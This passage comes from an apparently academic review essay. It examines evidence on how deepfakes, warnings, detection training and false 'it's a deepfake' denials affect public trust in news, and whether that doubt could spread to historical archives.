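Ternovski and colleagues caution against concluding that every kind of information about deepfakes causes disbelief. They tested an alarming message like those often used in the press, and a calmer message might do less harm.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, compared alarming and balanced coverage of disinformation in an experiment with 1,790 Americans. One group read an article that stressed the dangers of disinformation. A second read an article that acknowledged disinformation exists but also covered the evidence that its reach and influence are limited. The control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, readers of the alarming article saw disinformation as a greater threat, and readers of the balanced article saw it as a smaller one. The alarming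 article also increased support for heavy restrictions on online speech and reduced satisfaction with the state of democracy, although the effects were small.

Wording therefore changes how frightened people are, even when both articles draw on real research. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not ask anyone to judge a genuine item, so it is unclear whether wording also protects trust in genuine items. Their articles also covered disinformation in general rather than AI. If fear leads people to lower their cut-off, a balanced article should help, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with genuine and fake pictures.

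Training can do more than a calm warning because it tells people what to look for. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* compared five short trainings with no training among 1,200 Americans. Afterwards, each person judged five real photographs and ten AI-made images. The table shows three of the trainings, with d′ and c values roughly calculated from the published averages.

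| Training | AI images called fake | Real photographs called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips on common flaws | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| The same tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

Both sets of tips improved detection significantly, and d′ rose in both groups. The researchers also conclude that none of the training increased scepticism towards real photographs. That conclusion is too strong for the tips with example pictures, because people who received them rejected 20% of the real photographs, compared with 16% in the untrained group. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 9 percentage points. The drop in c suggests that this training worked partly by making people more ready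 to say "fake". There is stronger evidence that the written tips avoided this side effect, since they improved accuracy on AI images by 7.5 points and reduced it on real photographs by only 1 point.

The test also favoured anyone who says "fake" often, because two-thirds of its images were AI-made. If people recognised fake and genuine images at the same rates in a feed with 20% fakes, they would answer 79.4% correctly without training, 80.2% with written tips and 78.9% with example pictures. The training that looked best in the experiment would be of no use in such a feed, and it would do slight harm in an archive, where almost everything is genuine.

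The explanation of how AI makes images had no clear effect on how people judged either kind of picture. For real photographs, the confidence interval rules out a loss of 5 points or more, which is some evidence that people can learn about the technology without becoming more suspicious. But everyone in the experiment, including the untrained group, knew that some of the images would be fake, so the explanation could add little to their suspicion. People who have never thought about AI images might respond differently.

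Two weeks later the benefits of the tips had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant. People who had received either set recognised about 68% of the AI images, compared with 64% in the untrained group. Schools and memorials that use such tips would probably have to repeat them.

General warnings and training leave people to decide which items to doubt, whereas a label on a particular AI-made picture identifies the item.

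### False denials by politicians

When a politician falsely calls a genuine report fake, people receive a warning from someone with a motive to mislead them. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on this tactic, conducted in 2021 and 2022 with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read a text or watched a video about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made offensive remarks. The researchers then showed some participants an invented response from the politician.

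The responses used two strategies. The first appealed to general uncertainty. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, the researchers' plain summary, describes the politician as asserting that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out ..." The second blamed political opponents and tried to rally supporters. In most of the experiments, the control group saw no response.

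In the first experiment, 44% of the people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read either false denial, 32% to 34% said so, a drop of 10 to 12 percentage points. In an exact repeat in November 2022, the share fell from 58% to about 49%. Across all the experiments with text, the denials raised support by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable, so the denials did more than give loyal supporters an excuse to stay loyal.

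Video was much harder to deny. Three of the four tests found no clear benefit for the politician. In the other, in November 2022, the denial that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 s.d. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people may have become more aware of deepfakes, since the share who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the repeat. That would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction that the dividend grows as the public learns about fakes. But if awareness were the cause, the appeal to general uncertainty should also have started to work against video, and it didn't. Heightened party feeling is at least as good an explanation, since the congressional elections had just taken place.

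The comparison between text and video is also imperfect. After a video, the politician claimed that someone had made a deepfake. After a text, he only called the story false and misleading, which is an easier claim to believe. The text was a report of what the politician had said, whereas a historical document such as a signed order is itself evidence, so the results don't show that documents are easier to deny than films.

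To test whether blaming misinformation works better than other responses, Schiff and colleagues ran another experiment with 2,996 people. The politician apologised, denied the story without mentioning misinformation, or blamed misinformation. Blaming misinformation led to 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore come from denial itself, which politicians could use long before AI. Plain denials may also work better now than they used to because people know about fakes, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no earlier period for comparison.

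The denials' effect on trust in the media matters more for UNESCO's warning than the politician's gain does. Compared with silence, the denials did not significantly lower this trust in any of the four experiments that tested it. A rough pooling of the published estimates for denials that appeal to uncertainty gives a drop of 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a drop of 0.08 to a rise of 0.01. One such denial is therefore unlikely to lower trust much, but a small effect is possible and could matter if denials are frequent.

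Trust in the media was lower after either denial than after an apology, by 0.12 s.d. for the misinformation claim and 0.09 s.d. for the plain denial. The two denials did not differ significantly. The apology probably raised trust, because the politician confirmed that the report was true. So a false denial can keep the media from gaining trust, even if it doesn't reduce the trust they already have.

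Corrections may help. In one experiment, the politician's gain disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. But the gain without it was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely significant, so there was little for the fact-check to remove.

Schiff and colleagues collected their last data in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. People now have far more reason to believe that a video could be fake. Reports of people dismissing genuine videos as AI continue, and the Greek article *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026) covers examples involving Tesla and Benjamin Netanyahu, among others. These reports show that people use the tactic, but not whether it works.

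Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) returned to video evidence in a newer experiment. According to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*, more than 180 people watched authentic videos of politicians whose slurred speech suggested they had been drinking. The politician then either apologised or falsely blamed a deepfake, and participants judged the politician's leadership and how far someone might have manipulated the video. With about 90 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 s.d. or more, roughly twice the effect that Schiff and colleagues found for text. There was also no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the experiment can't show whether any difference arises because the false claim helps the politician or because the apology hurts. Researchers still need to run an experiment as large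 as Schiff and colleagues' with today's public.

### Genuine recordings taken for deepfakes in Sudan

People who call a genuine recording fake don't always have something to hide. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in Pennsylvania in which police accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Video experts found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye". In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that his concession video was a deepfake, although it was genuine and he had posted it himself.

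In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied such reactions in Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. AI-made disinformation was still rare in Sudanese feeds at the time, but people often suspected that content was made with AI. If that is right, general doubt can spread without much exposure to fakes.

In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol tried to benefit from the liar's dividend by saying that AI had generated a leaked recording of himself and others. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement, while 1.9% accepted it. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording seemed too complex for AI at the time, because it contained inside jokes, local slang and overlapping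 voices. Others cited Ardol's reputation.

For comparison, Mohamed examined 106 comments on a post with a deepfake, a voice recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Of these comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons commenters gave for distrusting the fake concerned AI. More often they attacked the person who had posted it, and some thought the recording was genuine but defended what the commander seemed to say. Commenters were mostly right about both the genuine recording and the fake, but they may simply have rejected whatever came from someone they disliked.

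The comments are also a poor sample of public opinion. People who comment on a politician's post tend to have strong views about him, and the most-liked comments are the ones that other users agreed with. The count leaves out readers who believed Ardol but did not comment. The 91.4% figure shows that a false denial can fail badly with a hostile audience, but not how often such denials fail.

A rumour about the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was more successful. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the claim that he was dead and that any later footage of him was fake. In a survey about the rumour by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 52.6% of the 378 people who had seen a later video of him believed it was real, while 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed attributes this distrust partly to wishful thinking, since many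 people hated Hemedti or hoped his death would end the war. This resembles the party differences that Barari and colleagues found among American voters.

The 47.4% is high for genuine footage of a living man, but AI can't account for all of it. The figure includes people who were only unsure, and other versions of the rumour involved a twin, a stand-in and a humanoid robot. Someone who believed Hemedti had a twin would have doubted the video even if they had never heard of deepfakes. To find out how much AI added to the doubt, a survey would have to ask the doubters what they thought they were seeing.

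## Finding out whether lower trust lasts, adds up and changes behaviour

UNESCO warned of gradual erosion, which would require doubt to last and add up. Most experiments on deepfakes and warnings can't test this, because the researchers asked about trust only minutes after people saw a video or read an article. Researchers who followed up later found smaller effects. Views of the politicians in Hameleers' altered videos mostly recovered within a week, and the benefits of tips on spotting AI images had shrunk after two weeks.

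### How small effects add up

Vaccari and Chadwick estimated that a deceptive cut of the fake Obama video lowered trust in social media news by 0.015 points by making viewers uncertain. If someone saw one such fake every day, and each had the same permanent effect, their trust would fall by about 5.5 points in a year. The scale is only 3 points wide, and someone who started at the experiment's average of about 0.7 would reach the bottom after 47 days. So either the effects fade or later fakes lower trust less than earlier ones.

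Fading sets a limit on the total. Let e be the effect of one fake and r the share of the accumulated effect that survives until the next day. Each day the new total is r times the old total, plus e. It stops growing once fading removes as much as the new fake adds:

total = e ÷ (1 − r)

If half of the effect fades each day, r is 0.5 and the total settles at −0.03 points, only twice the effect of a single fake. If half fades each week, r is about 0.906 and the total settles near −0.16 points, or roughly 0.2 s.d. The table also covers the possibilities that people get used to fakes, so that each one has 90% of the effect of the one before, and that a tenth of each effect is permanent while the rest halves every week.

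| What happens to the effect of each fake | After one week | After four weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | −0.11 | −0.42 | −5.5 (impossible) |
| Half fades each day | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Half fades each week | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| Nothing fades, but people get used to fakes | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| A tenth is permanent, the rest halves each week | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.69 |

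The last three rows are close together after four weeks, but after a year, nearly all the initial trust is gone in the row where a tenth of each drop is permanent. Evidence that most of an effect disappears within weeks doesn't rule out erosion, because a small remainder could still add up. After a single fake, that remainder would be about 0.002 s.d., and an experiment would need roughly four million people in each group to detect it.

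Repeated exposure would be easier to study than a single exposure. Researchers could show one group a different fake every day for four weeks and another group harmless clips, then measure trust at the end and again some months later. If half the effect fades each week, the groups would differ by about 0.2 standard deviations at the end. Detecting that would take about 400 people in each group, compared with nearly 40,000 for a single exposure. The existing evidence is less direct. It includes an experiment that followed readers for months after a single quiz, repeated surveys of the same people, and experiments that varied the number of false items in one sitting.

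### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, describes the idea behind it in Nieman Lab's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. Trustworthiness should become more valuable if it becomes scarce, so people who realise how hard fakes are to recognise might pay more for news they trust.

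Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the SZ invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up, to take a quiz. Each of the 17,199 participants got one of two versions at random. In the AI version, readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image. They had to say which was AI-generated, and could answer left, right, both or neither. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken.

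Readers of the AI version answered 28% of the questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. More than a third got all three questions wrong. The control group answered 88% correctly and found the quiz much easier. The AI quiz therefore worked as a warning, because readers learned from their own difficulty that they couldn't rely on their eyes.

Everyone then answered questions about misinformation and about trust in six sources: the SZ, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok. For about 6,000 people, the researchers could also link the answers to visits and subscriptions. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) gave fuller results in slides with the same title. The averages in the table cover both groups.

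| Outcome | Average | Effect of the AI quiz | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation (0 to 6) | 5.61 | +0.223 | +0.3 s.d. |
| Index of trust in the six sources (0 to 3) | 1.36 | −0.037 | −0.1 s.d. |
| Trust in the SZ (0 to 3) | 2.90 | −0.019 | −0.06 s.d. |
| Price that readers said they would pay | 21.0 | −0.09 | Not significant |
| Daily visits to SZ pages, first three days | 4.69 | +0.114 | About +2.5% |
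| Still subscribed after five months | 96.5% | +1.2 percentage points | Nearly a third fewer cancellations |

The quiz clearly affected concern but had a small effect on trust. Trust in the SZ fell by the equivalent of 19 in every 1,000 readers moving down one answer. Trust in each source fell by 0.04 to 0.07 s.d., less than the 0.1 s.d. for the index. The index figure is larger mainly because averaging six answers evens out some of the differences between people. This makes the s.d. smaller, so a similar fall in points is larger relative to it.

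People who had just said they trusted the SZ slightly less then visited the newspaper slightly more often and were less likely to cancel. The amount they said they would pay did not change, so a survey alone would have shown more worry, less trust and no extra demand.

### How long the change in behaviour lasted

Campante and colleagues compared each reader's visits after the quiz with those in the three weeks before it, then compared the change between the two groups. In the first five days, the AI group made 0.085 extra visits per person per day. The estimates for the next three five-day periods were 0.063, 0.051 and 0.033, none of which was statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect therefore began to shrink within days. *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price, 2025), a summary for a publishers' trade body, is less accurate in describing it as lasting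 "more than two weeks before tapering off".

Taken at face value, the four estimates fit an effect on visits that halves about every 11 days. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that rate, and the effect on trust might fade at a different one. But if the 0.015-point drop in trust from each daily deepfake faded this slowly, the total drop would settle near 0.24 points rather than 0.16.

The effect on subscriptions, by contrast, grew after the extra visits had largely faded. The gap between the groups was 0.4 percentage points after two months, 0.7 after three, 0.8 after four and 1.2 after five. Perhaps readers remembered the quiz when they next considered cancelling, or a few extra visits in March strengthened a habit. Chance may also have played a part, because the five-month result is based on only about 90 cancellations in the AI group and 125 in the control group. The 95% confidence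 interval for the five-month gap runs from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

Campante (2025) registered trust, browsing and subscriptions as the main outcomes of *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* before the experiment began. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked outcomes because the results looked good. However, the registration doesn't specify exact periods for browsing or subscriptions, so they could still choose to emphasise visits over three days and subscriptions over five months. They do report the other periods, which show that the effect on visits shrinks.

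Campante and colleagues also tested other explanations for the extra visits. The visits did not come from social media links or from people returning to take more surveys, and the AI group did not click on more articles about AI. Frustration with a hard quiz is also an unlikely explanation, because people in the control group who found the geography quiz hard visited the SZ no more than those who found it easy.

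The estimated effects were greatest among readers who found the AI quiz hard, as Price emphasises, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Visits rose by 0.121 a day in this group and by 0.022 among the rest, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The researchers also point out that they did not randomly assign how hard people found the quiz.

### Why people may use a source more while trusting it less

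Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and every outlet sometimes makes errors. The model measures an outlet's errors by their variance, the square of their standard deviation. The higher the variance, the less readers want the outlet. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of an ordinary outlet. An outlet with good checks keeps some fakes out, so its variance rises by only α × Δ, where α is between 0 and 1.

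Suppose a newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with 2. AI adds 4 to the feed's variance, bringing it to 6. The newspaper keeps out three-quarters of that increase, so α is 0.25 and its variance rises by 1, to 2. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less than before, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 1 to 4. Someone who used to read both now has a better reason to choose the newspaper.

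The result depends on α. If the newspaper could not block any fakes, its variance would rise to 5 and its advantage would still be 1. Readers would have two worse sources and no new reason to prefer the newspaper, and some might stop following the news. The model therefore predicts a gain only for sources that block enough fakes, and only if readers know that they do.

The survey answers support part of this explanation. Trust fell for every source, as the model predicts, but the model also predicts larger losses for sources with weaker checks. In points, *Bild* and Instagram lost more than twice as much as the SZ, but TikTok lost about the same as the SZ. In standard deviations, the losses were similar for all six. Trust in X and TikTok already averaged about 0.25 out of 3, so the questions may not have been able to measure a larger loss. Readers may also have given the SZ credit for raising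 the problem through the quiz, rather than for its accuracy.

Two experiments in Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (2024) fit the model better. In them, news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less but print news more. Thorson thinks such coverage makes people value traditional journalistic standards more. Trust in the more careful source rose here, whereas it fell slightly in Munich.

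A British experiment suggests that using AI images has little effect on demand for news when people barely notice the AI. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. Many participants could not remember where the picture had come from, so the result doesn't show that they would have accepted an image they knew was AI-generated.

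The SZ's readers are also unusual. About 94% of those who took the quiz were subscribers, roughly half were 60 or older, and average trust in the newspaper was 2.9 out of 3. The experiment included only 1,004 non-subscribers. The SZ's readers already had a source to turn to when the quiz unsettled them. Someone who trusts no newspaper might respond by following the news less, or by believing whichever account they already follow.

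The increase in visits also came almost entirely from frequent readers. Those who visited the SZ most before the experiment, about 11 times a day on average, made 0.26 extra visits a day, while light readers made almost none. This shows that people strongly attached to a source can rely on it more when they become worried, but it gives little reason to expect that worry will bring people to a source they rarely use.

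### The February 2026 follow-up

In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and presented the results as longer-run outcomes. Concern about misinformation was 0.016 points lower in the treated group than in the control group (standard error 0.046). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to +0.07, which excludes even half of the original 0.223-point rise.

The slides do not state what treatment the researchers gave these readers, or when, and the meaning of the result depends on both. If these readers took the AI quiz in early 2025, their concern returned to normal within a year. But the readers who took the quiz then were the original sample, and the slides describe this sample as a different one.

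The readers may instead have come from a second experiment, which Campante and colleagues (2025) registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*. It ran from 26 September to 1 October 2025 with about 150,000 SZ subscribers. A third of them received an email linking to an article that used a quiz to teach readers how to spot deepfake videos. Another third received a link to an unrelated article, and the rest received no email. If the readers came from this experiment, the follow-up took place four to five months after the treatment.

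However, the registration lists only browsing and subscriptions as outcomes, and no published source links it to the February survey. The treatment also differed in that it taught people how to recognise fakes, which might have calmed them. If the survey compared everyone who had received the link with everyone who hadn't, people who never opened the article would have diluted any effect. Comparing the result with the first experiment's +0.223 would then tell us little about how fast concern fades.

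It is also possible that people took a quiz as part of the February survey. In that case, any effect would have had no time to fade, and the result would be a failure to repeat the original finding, perhaps because readers had learned about AI images in the meantime. The heading "longer-run outcomes" makes this unlikely. Until the researchers publish the date of the treatment, the follow-up can't provide a rate of fading for the calculation above.

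The results for trust are less informative still. The table compares them with the first experiment.

| Source | First effect on trust (points) | Follow-up effect (points) | 95% confidence interval in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | −0.019 | +0.005 | −0.005 to +0.015 |
| ARD and ZDF | −0.023 | −0.009 | −0.040 to +0.022 |
| *Bild* | −0.049 | −0.007 | −0.078 to +0.064 |
| X | −0.031 | −0.018 | −0.069 to +0.033 |
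| Instagram | −0.047 | −0.011 | −0.080 to +0.058 |
| TikTok | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.074 to +0.028 |

For every source except the SZ, the interval includes both zero and the original fall, so trust may have recovered completely or not at all. The SZ's interval excludes the original fall, but average trust in the newspaper was 2.997 out of 3, so the question could not detect a difference between the groups. If people answered in whole points, the published average and s.d. fit only one pattern, in which 1,189 people gave the highest answer and one gave the lowest. Such agreement suggests an exceptionally loyal sample or a change in how the researchers recorded the answers.

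### Surveys that return to the same people

Panel studies, which question the same people several times, cover longer periods than most experiments. Researchers usually can't assign participants to see misinformation, so they have to rule out reverse causation. Exposure to fakes could lower someone's trust in the news, but someone who already distrusts the news could also go looking for alternative sites and find more fakes there. Either would produce a link between exposure and distrust.

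Surveying the same people more than once lets researchers compare those who started with the same level of trust. Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation in action*, surveyed 3,000 Americans shortly before and after the 2018 congressional elections, and 227 of them agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the sites they visited. People who had visited at least one site on a list of fake news outlets reported 5% lower trust in the media in the second survey than otherwise similar people who hadn't.

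The 5% difference appears only after the model adjusts for earlier trust, politics, news habits and other characteristics. That may be the right way to analyse the data, but the unadjusted figures show no fall in average trust among people who visited such sites. It was 2.5 on a five-point scale both before and after the election, and 2.2 both times among those who didn't visit them.

Ognyanova and colleagues acknowledge that reverse causation remains possible. Suppose someone loses trust in journalists in early November because a friend persuades him that they lie, and a week later he starts visiting fake news sites. He had the same trust as others in the first survey and has less in the second, so in the model the fall looks like an effect of the sites. The researchers did rule out right-leaning news in general as the explanation, since visits to genuine right-leaning news were not associated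 with lower trust in the media.

If the loss of trust adds up with each visit, people who visited the sites often should have lost more trust than people who visited rarely. Ognyanova and colleagues found no such simple relationship, and therefore recorded only whether a person had visited any of the sites. They could easily have missed one, because the study had only 227 people, a few of them very heavy users. The sites also often accuse journalists of bias outright, so readers may have lost trust because they believed the accusations, which is not the kind of doubt UNESCO warns about.

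*A Downward Spiral?* (2021) covers a longer period, using three surveys of the same people in Chile between 2017 and 2019. Those who initially believed more dubious claims later trusted the news media less, and those with less trust later believed more dubious claims. But the relationship was weak, and the researchers concluded there was no evidence of a downward spiral, in which the two feed each other until trust collapses.

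If false belief and lower trust each increase the other only weakly, they don't spiral. Suppose that one extra point of false belief lowers trust by 0.1 points, and each point of lost trust raises false belief by 0.1 points. The first extra point of false belief then adds another 0.01 points, the next round adds 0.0001, and the total barely exceeds 1.01. The growth would run away only if the two effects multiplied together reached 1. These numbers are invented, but the Chilean results suggest that the real ones are also small. However, the Chilean study measured false beliefs, and AI-made content was not yet common at the time.

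Distrust can grow quickly in a crisis. *With time comes trust* followed 1,742 Dutch people through five surveys in six months of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that they increasingly perceived the information around them as false. People who used social media more also perceived more misinformation, but this link was found within each survey, so it doesn't show which came first. The study also had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic.

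### Perceived exposure to deepfakes

Some surveys ask people how often they think they have seen deepfakes. *The Role of Self-Efficacy and Intellectual Humility* (2025), for instance, relates perceived exposure to media cynicism, on the theory that deepfakes make people less sure what is real. Reverse causation is an even greater problem here, because cynicism can affect how often people report seeing deepfakes as well as what they choose to watch.

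When a survey asks people how many deepfakes they have seen, exposure can appear to go with cynicism even if nobody has seen one. Suppose two people watch the same ten genuine videos. One believes them all and reports having seen no deepfakes. The other is cynical, dismisses four as AI and reports having seen four. The Sudanese who mistook genuine footage of Hemedti for a deepfake would also have reported seeing one.

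In the American panel, perceived exposure to fake news was only loosely related to actual exposure. When asked how often they saw fake news on social media, people whose browsers had visited fake news sites averaged 3.3, compared with 3.0 for those whose browsers had not. The standard deviation was about 1, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Some of the overlap arises because the question covered social media while the browser data covered website visits, but perceived exposure is still a poor substitute for a record of what people saw.

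### More fakes at once and the same fake again

Experiments can directly vary how much false content people see. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) asked Americans to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines and varied the share of false ones from 17% to 83%. The two experiments had 2,735 participants and 49,158 ratings (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2023 preprint). That is about 18 headlines per participant, of which between about three and about fifteen were false. Participants who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards.

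The researchers assigned the doses at random, which rules out reverse causation, so this result is good evidence that seeing more fakes in one sitting lowers trust further. But participants saw the fakes and gave their answers in a single session, so the experiments couldn't test whether any of the loss lasts beyond it. Even the lowest dose contained a far higher share of false news than most people ordinarily read. And by Bayes' rule, someone who has just seen fifteen false headlines out of eighteen has good reason to be wary of the next.

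Seeing the same fake more than once can instead make people more likely to believe it. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a study of 8,070 people in eight countries. In one viral deepfake, Kim Kardashian appears to say that she manipulates people online for money. Participants who had already seen it on social media were more likely to believe the claim when they saw it again in the study. The same was true of deepfakes of Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise.

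The researchers attribute this to the illusory truth effect, in which familiar statements are easier to process and therefore seem more likely to be true. The effect was stronger among people who got their news mainly from social media. However, the researchers did not control who had seen the deepfakes before the study. People who had seen them may have differed in other ways from those who hadn't, and people who found a video convincing may have been more likely to remember it. An experiment that showed the video twice to a randomly chosen group would provide better evidence.

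If repetition does have this effect, the number of fakes someone sees is a poor measure of how much doubt to expect. Someone who sees ten different pictures of invented prisoners might learn that such pictures are common, and may then doubt a genuine photograph. A viewer who sees the same picture of Henek in ten posts might come to believe that he existed, which is a false belief about the camps but gives no new reason to doubt anything else. Because the Facebook pages copied one another, a user could have either experience.

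### Why national trends can't isolate AI

Trust in news has fallen in many countries while AI-made content has spread. The best-known international figures come from an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, most recently published in *Digital News Report 2026* (Egan, Robertson and colleagues, 2026). According to the university's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, 37% of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets trust the news, the lowest figure since the institute began measuring trust in 2015. Trust fell in 29 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

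AI could have caused part of this. If 40% of a population trusts the news and everyone loses 0.1 s.d. of trust, as readers of the SZ did right after the quiz, the share falls to about 36%. A lasting effect of that size would show up in a survey this large. But many other changes could produce the same fall, and we can't tell the cause from a national average.

Several such changes happened together. The Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) reports that interest in news has fallen in many markets, and that people now get their news more from social media and video platforms than from publishers. The shift to platforms could lower average trust even if nobody changed their mind about any source. For example, if people trusted 60% of what they read in newspapers and 30% of what they saw on platforms, overall trust would fall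 from 48% to 42% as platforms grew from 40% to 60% of their news. The survey's overview also mentions shifting alliances and strain on world trade, which may affect trust in institutions generally.

To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need places or groups that differ in their exposure to AI fakes but not in these other respects. The 48 markets don't provide that comparison. AI image generators and chatbots have spread across borders, but trust did not fall in 19 of the markets, so AI can't be the whole explanation. AI might still have lowered trust everywhere while something else, such as a change of government or less hostile coverage of the press, offset the loss in those 19.

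## Testing whether doubt about media reaches historical sources

The readers who took the quiz in Munich rated newspapers, broadcasters and social media platforms, but not historical documents or the archives that hold them. Their ratings are relevant to historical sources only if doubt about media extends to those sources, which depends on what people think a fake is an example of.

Someone who finds out that a picture on Facebook is AI-made might conclude that Facebook is full of fakes, in which case their doubt should be limited to Facebook. If they conclude instead that photographs can't be trusted, their doubt should extend to an archive's photographs but not its handwritten registers. If they conclude that anyone can now fake anything, it should extend to both. UNESCO's warning holds only if people draw one of the two broader conclusions.

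The experiments on news had mixed results. In *After Deception*, people who learned they had watched a deepfake found audio-visual media in general less credible. The AI quiz slightly lowered trust even in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. But in Thorson's experiments, coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print. An archive has more in common with a printed newspaper than with a social media feed, so trust in it could plausibly rise or fall slightly.

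### How archives differ from feeds

Doubt about media is less likely to reach archives because archives document provenance, so a reader who doubts a photograph has something to check. Historians also compare a letter with other letters, registers and memoirs, and a forgery that contradicts all of these tends to attract attention.

The third difference is that few people consult archives directly. Most learn about the past from teachers, books, films and museums, so their trust in an archive is largely trust in the people who have used it. They therefore have few occasions to doubt a particular record, and little experience of archives to weigh against a bad impression from elsewhere.

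However, many people see historical photographs in the same feeds as other posts, often without a credit. Even a credit may not help, because the users who, according to Sawicki, called photographs AI-generated were commenting on the Auschwitz Museum's own posts.

The fourth link in the argument therefore covers two claims. One is that people come to doubt historical photographs they see in a feed, and the other is that they come to doubt the institution that holds the originals. The first requires only a little extrapolation from the existing experiments, while the second requires a lot.

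### Doctored photographs of public events

Psychologists were studying fake photographs of historical events well before generative AI. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) tested how such pictures affect what people remember. According to a teaching summary, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, the researchers added a crowd to both sides of the well-known picture of a man in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989. They also added police officers and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a picture of a peaceful march past the Colosseum in Rome. Each of 187 Italian students saw one picture of each event, either genuine or doctored, and answered questions from memory.

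Of the students who saw the doctored picture of Rome, 67% recalled that people had been injured, compared with 34% of those who saw the genuine one. The doctored picture of Beijing raised estimates of how many people took part, but it did not make the event seem more violent. UC Irvine's notice *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) merges these two results, saying that people remembered both events as bigger and more violent. In a second experiment, 112 people aged 50 to 84 saw the same pictures. Those who saw the doctored picture of the march were less inclined to join a similar demonstration.

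These students had no particular reason to suspect the pictures. In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash (2018) tested whether a fake photograph affects people even when they can tell it is fake. The first of three British experiments used a photograph of the torch relay before the 2012 Olympics. A graphic artist added protest placards and riot police and made the runner look worried. One group saw the genuine photograph, another saw the fake, and a third saw the fake with a prominent note that it had been photoshopped.

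The other two experiments used the royal wedding of 2011. In these, the third group saw a deliberately bad fake instead of a note. The fake had figures of the wrong size and a police motorcycle with no front wheel. In all three experiments, people then estimated how many spectators in every thousand had come to protest. The table gives the median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.

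| Event and number of people | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Fake with a note or obvious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay, 203 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, 174 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding again, 217 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Across the three experiments, the convincing fakes raised the estimates by 0.70 s.d. and the unconvincing ones by 0.50 s.d. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0.40 s.d., so obvious flaws may have weakened the effect considerably or hardly at all. In the last row, the medians for the genuine photograph and the unconvincing fake are equal, but the estimates overall were significantly higher after the fake.

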